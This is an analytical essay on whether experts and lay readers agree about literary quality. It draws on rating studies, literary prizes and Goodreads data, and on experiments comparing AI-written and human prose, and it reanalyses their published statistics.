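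The low figure for poems may also partly reflect which poets did the rating, since experts on very short poems don't always agree among themselves. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five teachers and judges of haiku and language rated haiku by undergraduates. Agreement was below .20 even for the average of all five, so the researchers dropped the ratings. Their measure counts a harsh judge and a lenient one as disagreeing even if both put the poems in the same order, so the judges' rankings may have been closer than that figure suggests. The ten poets of 2008 were much more consistent, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a second panel of poets, and a correlation of .22 from one set of science-fiction haiku is a weak basis for a claim about poetry in general.

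Familiarity probably plays some part. A proper test would give the same lay readers long and short texts in both forms and measure how much of each form they read.

### Adult readers and professional prose

Lay and expert ratings could well match less closely on professional prose than on ten-minute student texts. Assume the corrected correlation of .77 for stories arises because 77 per cent of the variance in each group's standard is common to both groups and the rest is specific to one. If the standard deviation of the shared qualities were half as large in another set of stories, and the qualities that only one group cares about varied just as much as before, the correlation would fall to about .46. This might happen with published stories, because editors have already removed the obvious failures.

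Recent studies of other kinds of text have found anything from a close match to no match. *Assessing writing quality using crowdsourced non-expert comparative judgement ratings* (2025) reports that crowd raters who compared essays in pairs judged them much as expert raters did, and that models of the two sets of ratings used similar linguistic features. Lay and expert raters may agree more on essays than on other texts, since most people who have been to school have some idea of what a good essay looks like.

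For news summaries, by contrast, expert and crowd ratings hardly correlated. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 automatic systems from 2021 or earlier. Three experts and five crowd raters had scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Both panels were reliable, at .79 and .83 for coherence, yet their average coherence scores correlated at .04, and the highest correlation on any of the four qualities was .07. Correcting for noise barely changes correlations this low.

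The experts' scores depended substantially on which system had written the summary, as one would expect if some systems write better than others. The crowd raters' scores had no detectable connection with the system and varied with the news article instead. The crowd raters agreed with one another partly because they tended to give similar marks to different summaries of the same article, so their agreement doesn't show that the public has its own taste in summaries. They may have been responding to the article's subject or to something about how the task was set up. The experts' agreement was also inflated, because they rated everything twice and could see one another's first scores the second time. Narayanan leaves open why the two groups diverged.

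In the poetry experiment, too, a low corrected correlation doesn't show that either panel was responding to creativity, and few studies of creativity ratings have tested whether judges are. According to the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*, Long and Wang reviewed 84 studies and found that most examined how consistent the judges were. The 106 students in the 2008 experiment agreed with each other, but they could have been agreeing about how funny the poems were or how easy they were to understand.

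For literary prose, the closest thing to a replication with adults is the 2025 test by Chakrabarty and colleagues, which had 516 general readers. But every pair included an AI passage, so the test can't show whether experts and general readers would rank two human passages differently. Marco and colleagues found that readers' preference profiles tended to follow expertise, but they also worked largely with collections that mix human and AI texts.

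In *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test with Short Anonymized Novel Fragments* (2020), 48 readers rated short passages from published Dutch novels without knowing the author or title. The passage from Erwin Mortier's *Godenslaap* came first, and the novel had ranked second in a large Dutch reader survey in 2013. The passage from Jessica Durlacher's *De held* came second, although the novel had ranked only 56th in the survey, and it beat a passage from A. F. Th. van der Heijden's *Tonio*, which had ranked seventh. The test had no expert panel, so it compares lay readers who saw about a page with lay readers who knew the whole book and its reputation.

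## Do prize-winning and canonical books please ordinary readers?

On average, ordinary readers like prize-winning and canonical novels about as much as other well-known novels, or slightly more. On Goodreads, a website where readers give books one to five stars, novels that won the Pulitzer Prize or were finalists for it have slightly higher ratings than most. Novels by authors in the standard teaching anthologies have about average ratings. But when a book wins a major prize, its ratings fall, while those of the runners-up stay level. These readers all chose their own books, so their ratings are harder to interpret than ratings from an experiment.

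### How a jury reaches a decision

The Booker Prize goes each year to a novel written in English. Publishers submit the candidates, about 150 in recent years, and a new panel of judges, usually five, reads them all. The judges meet to agree on a longlist of 12 or 13, then a shortlist of six, and finally a winner.

The winner may not be the novel with the highest average rating from the judges. Suppose two judges give novel A ten out of ten and the other three give it four, while all five give novel B six. A has the higher average, 6.4 against 6.0, but B wins a vote by three to two. If A's two admirers refuse to accept B, the panel may settle on a third novel that nobody ranked first. Sometimes the judges cannot agree on one winner. In 1974 they split the prize between Nadine Gordimer's *The Conservationist* and Stanley Middleton's *Holiday*, the novel that publishers and agents rejected in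 the 2006 hoax. In 2019 they split it between Margaret Atwood and Bernardine Evaristo, although the rules allowed only one winner.

Discussion also makes the judges' opinions less independent. If one persuasive judge wins over two colleagues, their three votes may contain little more information than one. But discussion can also improve everyone's decision when one judge points out something the others missed.

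Prizes also serve purposes other than finding the best book. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, the literary scholar James English's *The Economy of Prestige* describes awards as exchanges of prestige and fame as well as money. The giver and the receiver want different things, and neither cares only about artistic excellence. English thinks the Booker owes part of its success to the press scandal that surrounds it every year. A Booker winner is therefore a poor substitute for the average judgment of a panel of experts, even when every judge is an expert reader.

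### Do winners outlast the runners-up?

If juries could reliably identify the best novel on a shortlist, winners should stay in print longer than the novels they beat. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, tested this with 70 novels that won or were shortlisted for the Booker between 1969 and 1982. He had no sales figures, so he counted the editions of each novel that Amazon offered in July 2002. He used editions from the first ten years after the nomination to measure commercial success and those from years 11 to 20 to measure lasting quality, assuming that buyers had forgotten the prize by then.

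In the first ten years, winners had slightly more editions than the other shortlisted novels, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second ten years, three of the 14 winners did better than their shortlisted rivals, nine did worse and two tied. Picking a novel at random from each shortlist would also have found the top one about three times in 14, since there were five novels for every winner.

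The jury's choice of winner therefore seems to have added little information beyond the shortlist. Ginsburgh compared winners only with other shortlisted novels, so he didn't test the jury's earlier decisions. He notes that a comparison with other books might have turned out differently.

Winners should also have had an advantage, because a prize can improve an artist's later reputation. Ginsburgh shows this with the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, where 12 finalists perform over six evenings in an order drawn by lot. Pianists who played on the first evening, or first on any evening, were less likely to finish near the top. Those who ranked higher because of a lucky draw later appeared in more record catalogues and received higher ratings from critics. If the Booker works the same way, it is even more surprising that its winners didn't outlast their rivals.

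Other research suggests that prizes do help a book's reputation. *Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Manshel and others in which prize-winning novels were more likely to be both popular on Goodreads and prominent in literary scholarship. But Ginsburgh found that no novel that won or was nominated for the Pulitzer between 1980 and 1989 was among the year's 15 bestselling books in the United States. The only Booker nominee to make that list between 1969 and 1989 was *The Satanic Verses*, and he attributes its sales more to the fatwa against Salman Rushdie than to the prize.

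### Why ratings fall after a win

Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey, who study organisations, examined how readers' opinions of a book change after it wins an award. They used 38,817 Goodreads reviews to compare 32 pairs of English-language books published between 2007 and 2011. One book in each pair had won an award such as the Booker, the National Book Award or the PEN/Faulkner Award, while the other had been a nominee (Chicago Booth Review, 2014).

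Dawn reports that over the next two years the winners' average ratings fell by about a quarter of a point, while the runners-up kept their high ratings. A quarter of a point is a lot on Goodreads, where most averages are close together. *A Matter of Perspective* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) uses data on about 9,000 novels, whose average ratings had a mean of 3.77 and a standard deviation of 0.36. Among those novels, losing a quarter of a point would move a book from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

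According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews*, Kovács and Sharkey considered several explanations. A prize may attract people who wouldn't normally choose that kind of book. Some readers may turn against a book because it has become popular. A prize may also raise expectations that the book then fails to meet.

To test whether the audience had changed, they used each reader's ratings of other books in the same genre to predict how that reader would rate the winning or losing book. Before the announcement, the predicted ratings for winners and losers were equal. Afterwards, the predicted ratings were lower for the winners. This is strong evidence that prizes attract less suitable readers, because disappointment with the winning book can't have affected the ratings that people gave to other books.

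The change of audience explained only part of the effect of winning, which disappeared only when Kovács and Sharkey also accounted for the rise in popularity. They interpret this second part as a backlash against popularity, but it could equally include disappointed expectations, because people expect a lot from a book that everyone is talking about. A study of restaurants in Great Britain and Ireland, summarised in National Affairs, makes this plausible. It found that diners' reviews improved after a restaurant lost Michelin stars. Lower expectations would produce that result, but so would a change in who ate there.

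In *A Matter of Taste*, the economists Lagios and Méon found that the Booker Prize persuades people to buy the winner but leaves them less satisfied, because their tastes differ from the jury's. They measured satisfaction by the star ratings and sentiment of Amazon reviews, according to an earlier version of the paper. They estimate that the average buyer's loss is small, at 8 per cent of the book's price, or $1.20 on a $15 novel.

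The same economists, Lagios and Méon, found a similar pattern in France. *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination* (2024) reports that the Goncourt, the country's main literary prize, raises a book's sales but also makes its Amazon reviews more likely to be negative. Their 2021 working paper compares the Goncourt with the Goncourt des Lycéens, which high-school students award to a book from the same list. The students' prize also raises sales but has no effect on the sentiment of reviews.

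If publicity alone annoyed readers, the students' prize should have harmed reviews too, but it did not. This supports the idea that the other prize harmed reviews because its jury's taste differs from the public's. The evidence is weaker because the two prizes are not equally prestigious. A less famous prize may raise expectations less, and readers may be more forgiving of a book that teenagers recommended.

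### Good novels and literary novels

A Goodreads user gives a book a single rating, which may reflect enjoyment, admiration or both. In the Dutch survey of 2013, readers rated general quality and literary quality separately. They agreed with the Booker jury about the literary quality of Julian Barnes's *The Sense of an Ending*, which won the prize in 2011. Its average rating for literary quality, 6.6 out of 7, was the highest of all 401 novels.

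*The Riddle of Literary Quality* gives the average scores for each category of novel, which the researchers took mainly from the publishers' labels:

| Category (number of novels) | General quality | Literary quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary novels (147) | 5.81 | 5.44 | 0.37 |
| Suspense (186) | 5.66 | 3.94 | 1.72 |
| Other (27) | 5.59 | 4.07 | 1.52 |
| Romance (41) | 5.27 | 2.95 | 2.32 |

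Literary novels have the highest average scores and romances the lowest, for both literary quality and general quality. Across categories, the two sets of averages correlate at about .89, weighted by the number of novels. But literary novels lead romances by 2.5 points for literary quality and by only half a point for general quality. The correlation also applies only to categories, and individual novels can do well on one scale and badly on the other. Four literary novels were among the ten books with the lowest scores for general quality. Nine of the ten books with the lowest scores for literary quality were romances, and none of those nine was in the bottom ten for general quality.

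The half-point gap between these genres would probably be wider if people had to read all of them. Karina van Dalen-Oskam and her team chose the novels mostly from lists of bestsellers and popular library loans, and respondents mainly rated books they had read. She concludes that the list didn't contain enough bad books to show what distinguishes a good novel from a bad one.

*Literary quality in the eye of the Dutch reader* (Koolen et al., 2020) reports that readers agreed about literary quality more than the researchers had expected. Some of that agreement may come from reputation. The survey also invited people to rate books they hadn't read, and 4,310 people who hadn't read *Fifty Shades of Grey* said they had an opinion about it. People who hadn't read the novels at the top of the literary ranking gave them about the same scores as people who had, but those who hadn't read the novels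 at the bottom scored them lower than readers did. Some respondents may therefore have given a prize-winner a high literary score because they knew it had won a prize.

Reputation probably doesn't fully explain the novels' scores, because their words also predict them. A paper by van Cranenburgh, van Dalen-Oskam and van Zundert, summarised in Huygens Institute's *The Riddle of Literary Quality in Open Access*, found that word frequencies account for most of what affects judgments of literariness, even in short fragments. This was also true among novels with higher literary ratings, so the result didn't come only from distinguishing romances from literary novels. The paper also reports biases related to genre and gender in the data.

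Men wrote all ten of the novels rated most literary, and women wrote all ten of those rated least literary. Genre explains the bottom of the ranking, since nearly all the romance authors were women, but it can't easily explain the top. The highest-ranked novel by a woman, Nicole Krauss's *Great House*, came 32nd. If women had written even a quarter of the literary novels, and gender made no difference to the scores, the chance of finding no woman in the first 31 places would be less than one in 7,000. This doesn't establish that readers marked women down for being women, because the men's and women's novels may have differed in style or subject.

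Genre does seem to explain most of the gap in literary quality ratings between novels written in Dutch, which averaged 4.95, and translations, which averaged 4.47. Almost half of the Dutch originals were literary novels, compared with 30 per cent of the translations. If every novel had received the average score for its genre, the Dutch originals would still have led by about 0.4 points.

A smaller survey suggests why readers don't always enjoy novels with a literary reputation. In a representative panel of 501 Dutch people, 84 per cent strongly agreed that they wanted to be swept away by a novel, while only 30 per cent agreed that they read novels for an intellectual challenge. People who liked to explore a novel's deeper layers usually wanted the other pleasures too, but the reverse didn't hold. So when a prize brings a difficult novel to a large audience, many of those readers will want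 only to be swept away.

### Goodreads stars and the canon

The best comparison for older novels comes from Feldkamp and colleagues, who gathered 14 measures of quality or success for more than 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. Their expert measures include prize lists, the Norton anthologies of English and American literature, and the authors who appear most often on college reading lists. The Goodreads ratings come from readers. Libraries reflect both kinds of judgment, because librarians choose the books but also respond to what borrowers want.

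The table gives some of the averages Feldkamp and colleagues report. The prize rows include finalists as well as winners. The correlations are estimates based on the standard deviation of 0.36 mentioned above.

| List | Novels | Average Goodreads rating | Estimated correlation with rating | Average number of libraries holding the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the Norton anthologies | 401 | 3.74 | −.01 | 688 |
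| Authors on college reading lists | 477 | 3.78 | .02 | 738 |
| Nobel Prize authors | 85 | 3.81 | .02 | 811 |
| National Book Award | 108 | 3.83 | .02 | 1,266 |
| Pulitzer Prize | 53 | 3.91 | .03 | 1,499 |
| Twentieth-century bestsellers | 139 | 3.94 | .07 | 1,291 |
| Authors with romance awards | 54 | 4.09 | .07 | 1,078 |
| All novels | about 9,000 | 3.75 | – | 536 |

The correlations are tiny partly because the lists are short. If a list contains a share p of all the novels, its correlation with the ratings is approximately

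correlation = (difference in average rating / standard deviation) × √(p × (1 − p))

Novels by authors with romance awards are almost a standard deviation above the average, but the correlation is only .07 because they make up just 0.6 per cent of the collection. The differences between the averages are therefore more informative than the correlation.

Feldkamp and colleagues conclude that works favoured by experts tend to score lower on Goodreads. Their averages support this only in comparison with the prize-winners and bestsellers. Novels by Norton authors score 0.01 below the average for the whole collection, and those by authors on reading lists score 0.03 above it. Readers don't seem to dislike the canon or to especially like it. The comparison is rough, because these two lists include every novel in the collection by a chosen author, so a famous novelist's forgotten early work counts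 as much as the book that students read.

Pulitzer novels' high ratings don't contradict the fall in ratings that Kovács and Sharkey found. A prize-winner can please readers more than the average novel does and still receive lower ratings than it would have if it had lost.

The expert measures also reflect more than one taste. The Norton anthologies, college reading lists and Penguin Classics tend to include the same novels, and the Nobel Prize overlaps with them. The Pulitzer and the National Book Award overlap with each other but much less with the canon. In *Good Books are Complex Matters*, Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024) found that different categories of acclaimed novels have distinct linguistic profiles. Anyone who trains a model on acclaimed fiction therefore has to choose which measures of acclaim to use.

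Goodreads users largely agree with experts about which novels are classics, and the lists they vote for of classics and of the best books of the twentieth century overlap with anthologies and reading lists. Yet the classics on the users' list average only 3.82 stars. At the time of the study, James Joyce's *Ulysses* had 3.75 stars from about 125,000 people, while the first Harry Potter novel had more than 4.3 from over eight million. Like the Dutch respondents, these readers seem to distinguish between an important book and one they enjoyed.

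A middling average can also hide strong disagreement. Aarhus University's *The book only gets 3 stars, but is considered great literature* describes a later analysis of about 2,000 middling-rated novels from the same collection. About 30 per cent of them counted as important by other standards, such as being taught or regarded as classics. Among these important novels, those with more ratings also had more varied ratings, but the other novels showed no such pattern. This may be because a famous novel gradually reaches people with very different tastes, though famous novels may also divide readers because they are more unusual.

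### Readers choose their books

Average stars can't show which of two books people in general would like more, because different people have rated them. Imagine 1,000 readers, of whom 100 prefer literary fiction, and suppose they would give a literary novel and a thriller these average ratings:

| | 100 readers who prefer literary fiction | 900 other readers | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary novel | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
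| Thriller | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.95 |

If people read only what suits them, the literary novel gets 4.2 stars and the thriller 4.0, so the literary novel appears to be better liked even though most people would prefer the thriller. If the literary novel then wins a prize and 33 of the other readers try it, they make up a quarter of its audience and its average falls to 3.95. This matches the quarter-point drop that Kovács and Sharkey observed, and it happens without any reader changing their mind about the book.

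The same process could explain why canonical novels don't score higher. Students have to read them even if they don't like that kind of fiction, while hardly anyone has to read a romance. Authors with romance awards had the highest average of any prize group on Goodreads, but romance had the lowest average for general quality of any category in the Dutch survey. Award-winning romance authors may be better than the romance authors on the Dutch list. The Goodreads ratings also probably come mostly from keen romance readers, while the Dutch survey attracted people who read widely.

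Readers may also apply different standards. Research on consumer ratings, described in an article republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, found that experienced buyers tend to choose better products, expect more of them and rate them more strictly. A better product can therefore have a lower average rating than a worse one. If readers do the same, an experienced reader who gives a literary novel three stars may admire it more than a casual reader admires a thriller they gave four.

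Researchers can correct for some of this. Kovács and Sharkey used each reader's ratings of other books to account for strictness and taste. In the Dutch survey, each person rated up to seven books picked at random from those they had read, so respondents couldn't rate only their favourites. They had still chosen what to read, though, and only an experiment that assigns the texts can remove that choice.

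## Do experts and lay readers disagree about AI-written prose?

Experts and lay readers disagree at least about prose that a model writes from a prompt. In a 2025 test, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave both groups the same passages. Writers from graduate writing programmes chose the AI passage over the human one about 27 per cent of the time, and general readers did so about 57 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained the model on an author's books, both groups preferred the AI passage, general readers by a wider margin. Unlike people who rate novels on Goodreads, these readers didn't choose what to read and weren't told who wrote it.

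### Fifty authors and three models

The test covered 50 well-known authors, including Virginia Woolf, Stephen King and Han Kang. The 28 writers from graduate programmes imitated these authors in passages of up to 450 words, for $75 each. They were given 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a real passage, whose content they had to follow. Three writers imitated each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each imitated every author once, with the same material as a prompt. Pairing each human passage with an AI passage gave 150 pairs, 50 for each model.

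The 28 writers then served as the expert readers but never judged their own passages. The researchers recruited the 516 general readers online in the United States and Britain. Readers judged quality and style separately, and saw the original passage only when judging style. Across this round and a later one with pairs from fine-tuned models, the readers made 10,920 judgments, half of them about quality.

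Both groups answered the same question about the same texts, which is rare in such studies. The wording of the question may have affected their answers, because it listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider but not originality. The experts may also have read more carefully than the general readers, because they earned $7.50 for each quality comparison while the general readers earned about $15 an hour.

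Early-career writers wrote the human passages in imitation of famous authors. The researchers left out the famous authors' own work because readers might recognise it or look it up, so the test doesn't show how AI prose compares with it. The expert readers also had the same training as the early-career writers, which may have inclined them towards the human passages.

### From odds ratios to percentages

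In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, expert readers favoured the human passages over the prompted AI passages for quality (odds ratio 0.13), while general readers favoured the AI passages (1.82). A ratio above 1 favours AI. The experts chose the human passage about 73 per cent of the time, though the paper's description of their ratio as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing could suggest eight times out of nine.

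The difference comes from how the researchers set up the calculation. They entered each judgment twice, once for the passage the reader chose and once for the passage the reader rejected. The published ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. But in a forced choice, picking one means rejecting the other, so the calculation counts the same preference twice. If p is the share of choices that went to AI, then

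odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

To recover the share, take the square root first:

p = √(odds ratio) / (1 + √(odds ratio))

The paper's probabilities confirm this. After fine-tuning, the experts' odds ratio was 1.87, which has a square root of 1.37. Dividing 1.37 by 2.37 gives 0.58, the probability the paper reports. The same calculation for the general readers' odds ratio of 5.42 gives 0.70, which also matches the paper.

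| Readers and AI passages | Odds ratio for quality | Share choosing AI | Share if one mistakes the ratio for simple odds | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 12% | 0.41 |
| General readers, prompted models | 1.82 | 57% | 65% | 0.08 |
| Experts, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 1.87 | 58% | 65% | 0.67 |
| General readers, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 5.42 | 70% | 84% | 0.12 |

The experts preferred human writing to prompted AI writing by about 2.7 to 1. General readers preferred the AI writing, but only by about 4 to 3.

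Careless reading can't explain why experts chose the AI passage less than half the time and general readers chose it more than half the time. Readers who pick at random choose the AI passage half the time on average, so they move their group's figure towards 50 per cent but not past it. If a third of the general readers' choices were random, AI passages must have won about 61 per cent of the rest. Sampling error can't explain the difference either, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 20 to 35 per cent for the experts and from 55 to 59 per cent for the general readers.

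### The gap depends on the model

The combined figures hide large differences between the three prompted models:

| AI passages | Experts choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 16 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 12 |

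The average across the three prompted models is 27 per cent for experts and 57 per cent for general readers. Converting the odds ratios gives the same figures.

Experts were less favourable than general readers towards every model, but GPT-4o was the only one whose prose experts rejected and general readers liked. Experts preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the human writers 43 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval of 33 to 54, so they may have had no real preference between the two. Their figure for Claude was still 16 points below that of general readers, a gap about three times its standard error. General readers split evenly between Gemini 1.5 Pro and the human writers. Experts' preferences also varied more from model to model, ranging over 24 points compared with 12 for general readers.

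### After training on an author's books

For the second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors on the list. They bought the author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a copy of the model to write each passage from its summary, leaving out the passage used in the test. Each fine-tuned model wrote one new imitation. Readers compared it with all three human imitations of the same author, which made 90 pairs.

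The experts' preferences changed much more than the general readers'. Experts chose prompted GPT-4o 19 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned version 58 per cent of the time, while general readers moved only from 62 to 70 per cent. Judgments of style changed even more in both groups. Experts found the prompted passages closer to the author's style in 29 per cent of comparisons and the fine-tuned passages closer in 74 per cent. For general readers, the figures were 51 and 80 per cent.

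The experts usually agreed on which passage in a pair was better. Any two of them gave the same answer about 84 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. Their overall 58 per cent preference for AI therefore came from favouring the AI passage in some pairs and the human passage in somewhat fewer, rather than from difficulty telling the passages apart. General readers favoured AI more strongly overall but agreed much less about individual pairs. Any two of them gave the same answer about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent expected by chance.

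The fine-tuned models had some advantages over the human writers. They had been trained on far more of the author's work than the prompt contained. GPT-4o also corrected grammar, typing errors and awkward phrases in their output, and the researchers regenerated any passage that omitted required content or copied the author's words. The human writers had no time limit, but the paper mentions no similar clean-up of their work.

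Results varied widely by author. The AI imitation of Cheryl Strayed won 93 per cent of the comparisons for quality, while those of Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee each won 49 per cent. The paper's finding that AI beat the human writers for 28 of the 30 authors mainly reflects the judgments of general readers, who made 63 of the 72 judgments for each author. Because the 90 pairs contain only 30 AI passages, a different set of 30 might have produced a somewhat different percentage. The 12-point gap between the groups is more reliable, since both groups read the same AI passages.

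### A majority vote is a different number

A second paper on the same experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports that experts preferred the human passages in 82.7 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent in the 2025 test. The 2025 figure is the share of individual choices, while the 2026 figure is the share of pairs in which at least two of the three expert readers chose the human passage. Majority voting enlarges a preference, so if every expert has a 73 per cent chance of choosing the human passage, a majority of three will choose it about 82 per cent of the time.

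The two papers report the same kappas for the experts and almost certainly use the same expert judgments. If so, only one set of whole numbers fits the individual shares, the majority votes and the kappas together:

| Votes of the three experts | Pairs with prompted AI (150) | Pairs with fine-tuned AI (90) |
|---|---|---|
| All three for the human passage | 75 | 29 |
| Two to one for the human passage | 49 | 5 |
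| Two to one for the AI passage | 4 | 17 |
| All three for the AI passage | 22 | 39 |

Even when the models were prompted rather than fine-tuned, all three experts preferred the AI passage in 22 pairs. With fine-tuned models, the experts were unanimous in 68 pairs, three quarters of the total, and preferred the human writer in 29 of them.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon used a smaller lay panel of 131 people, with five judging each pair. The lay majority chose AI in 56 per cent of pairs with prompted models and in 69 per cent after fine-tuning. Panels of five drawn from the 516 general readers in the other paper would have chosen AI in about 62 and 79 per cent, so the smaller panel seems to have liked AI writing less. The 56 per cent result is compatible with an even split, although the paper's abstract states that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing.

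The size of the lay panel also explains why the papers differ on whether fine-tuning closes the gap. Experts preferred fine-tuned AI in 62 per cent of pairs and the lay panel in 69 per cent, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon found was not a significant difference. But with 90 pairs per group, the difference would have had to be about 14 points to be significant. The larger sample had enough judgments to detect a smaller gap, and its results showed one.

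The papers agree about the experts' judgments because they use the same 28 experts and passages. They amount to one experiment, and a second panel of experts might have agreed less or preferred a different model.

### A second comparison with the same stories

The nearest thing to an independent check is a study of very short stories, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, by Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas. They asked 60 members of the British public and 60 language models to write a creative story of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After removing unsuitable entries, they had 431 stories.

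The study calls two of its raters experts, but they were psychology graduate students with creative writing experience, so "quasi-experts" is a better description. The two students rated all 431 stories on five-point scales without knowing which came from AI. Another 96 lay raters, recruited online, rated 273 of the stories, with five raters per story.

| Average creativity rating | Human stories | AI stories |
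|---|---|---|
| Two quasi-experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Lay raters | 2.45 | 3.65 |

The reversal was almost symmetrical, and it also appeared in ratings of originality, surprise and effectiveness. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the quasi-experts would score a random human story above a random AI story about 90 per cent of the time, while the lay panel would score the AI story higher about 86 per cent of the time. The gap is much wider than in the 2025 test, partly because each story's score combines several people's ratings.

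The result is stronger evidence for the direction of the 2025 finding than for its size. Two people can share a taste that other quasi-experts don't have. The AI stories were longer, so the panels may have disagreed about length as much as about AI. A rater can also find a story creative without liking it. When the lay raters explained how they told the stories apart, they tended to call the AI stories wordy and the human stories more enjoyable.

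In the experiments on student stories described earlier, quasi-experts gave ratings similar to those of professional writers, so it is reasonable to expect professionals to agree with the two psychology students here too. Nobody has tested this with these stories.

### Studies with only one kind of reader

Most other studies asked either experts or lay readers, not both. Marco and colleagues compared six earlier papers. AI did better in both studies with ordinary readers, while professional writers did better in both studies with literary experts. A study with writing students was roughly a draw, and the sixth used AI as the judge. The texts also differed between studies, so the type of reader may not explain the split.

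| Study | AI text | Human text | Readers | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Art or Artifice?* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* stories | 10 writers, teachers and agents | Human |
| *Pron vs Prompt* | GPT-4 Turbo | Synopses by Patricio Pron | 6 critics and scholars | Human |
| *A Confederacy of Models* | 12 models from 2023 | Stories by 5 writing students | 10 writing students | Neither |
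| Study of film synopses | Fine-tuned BART-large | Synopses by average writers | 68 business students | AI |
| Porter and Machery | ChatGPT-3.5 | Poems by canonical authors | Lay readers | AI |

*Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with Pron, a prize-winning Argentine novelist. Each supplied 30 titles for imaginary films, and both then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for all 60. GPT-4 wrote one set in Spanish and another in English, while Pron wrote only in Spanish. Critics and literary scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3 on several qualities. (A later paper by some of the same researchers lists these as seven-point scales.) Pron averaged 1.94 for creativity, about twice GPT-4's score. For originality of style he averaged 1.70, against 0.36 for GPT-4 in Spanish and 0.63 in English.

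GPT-4 received the top mark for creativity in 11 of 360 assessments, though never from two people for the same text. It wrote better when Pron supplied the title, and its average score for originality of style was then 57 per cent higher than with its own titles. How well a model does in such a contest therefore depends partly on who provides the idea. Pron's scores hardly depended on who had supplied the title. He told the researchers that he "did not like GPT-4 titles at all" and so tried to take them in completely different directions.

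Nobody told the critics which texts were Pron's, but they may have worked it out. Each critic read 60 texts by Pron and 60 by GPT-4, and had to guess whether a machine had written each one. The researchers found that GPT-4's style became easier to recognise as the critics read more of it.

They also criticise *Art or Artifice?*, in which Chakrabarty and colleagues compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. The human writers chose their own subjects, whereas the models had to build a story from someone else's plot summary. Editors had also selected the *New Yorker* stories, so an expert's preference for one of them is less surprising than a preference for a student's imitation would be.

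Readers with some training don't always prefer human writing when the writers are less accomplished. In *A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023), five creative-writing students and 12 models wrote about a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of the novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Ten other writing students each marked one story from every model and one by a person, so all the models had the same markers. The best commercial models matched or beat the students for fluency and coherence, but the students did better on creativity and humour. The comparison is rough because there were only five human stories.

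Porter and Machery (2024) found that lay readers often preferred ChatGPT-3.5's poems to those of canonical authors such as Shakespeare. This suggests that lay readers can prefer AI writing even when the human writers are very good. But the canonical poems may have been hard for modern readers to follow, and no panel of poets rated the same set.

The largest sample comes from a New York Times quiz in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI ones. This is close to the result of their own test, in which 57 per cent of general readers preferred the AI passages. However, participants knew from the quiz's title that they were comparing AI and human writing, so some may have tried to pick the human passage.

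These results come from models that have since been replaced, and researchers have been slow to test newer ones. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, still used ChatGPT-4o, and had 20 people read two of its stories and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. Apart from the *New Yorker* stories and their AI counterparts, most of the texts are also short, from a few sentences to about a page or two. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that a 450-word passage may not show how well a writer handles plot, structure or character development. None of these experiments used a whole novel or a panel of working editors, so they can't show whether the people who buy manuscripts would share the 28 writers' preferences.

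### What a label does

Blind tests measure how readers respond to the words alone. Outside an experiment, readers often know or suspect who wrote a text, and that changes their ratings. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University measured the effects of both the text and its supposed author in a study with 1,682 participants, described in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). They used three stories by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Each participant read one story (Il Foglio says all six) labeled as written by a human or an AI, and some of the labels were false.

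Participants rated the ChatGPT stories as better and more absorbing than the human ones, but they also gave higher ratings to any story they believed a person had written. An honestly labelled AI story would therefore lose some of the advantage it has in a blind test. The effect of the label is fairly certain because the study had many participants. The advantage of the AI text is less certain because the study used only three ChatGPT stories and three human ones, and other human stories might have done better.

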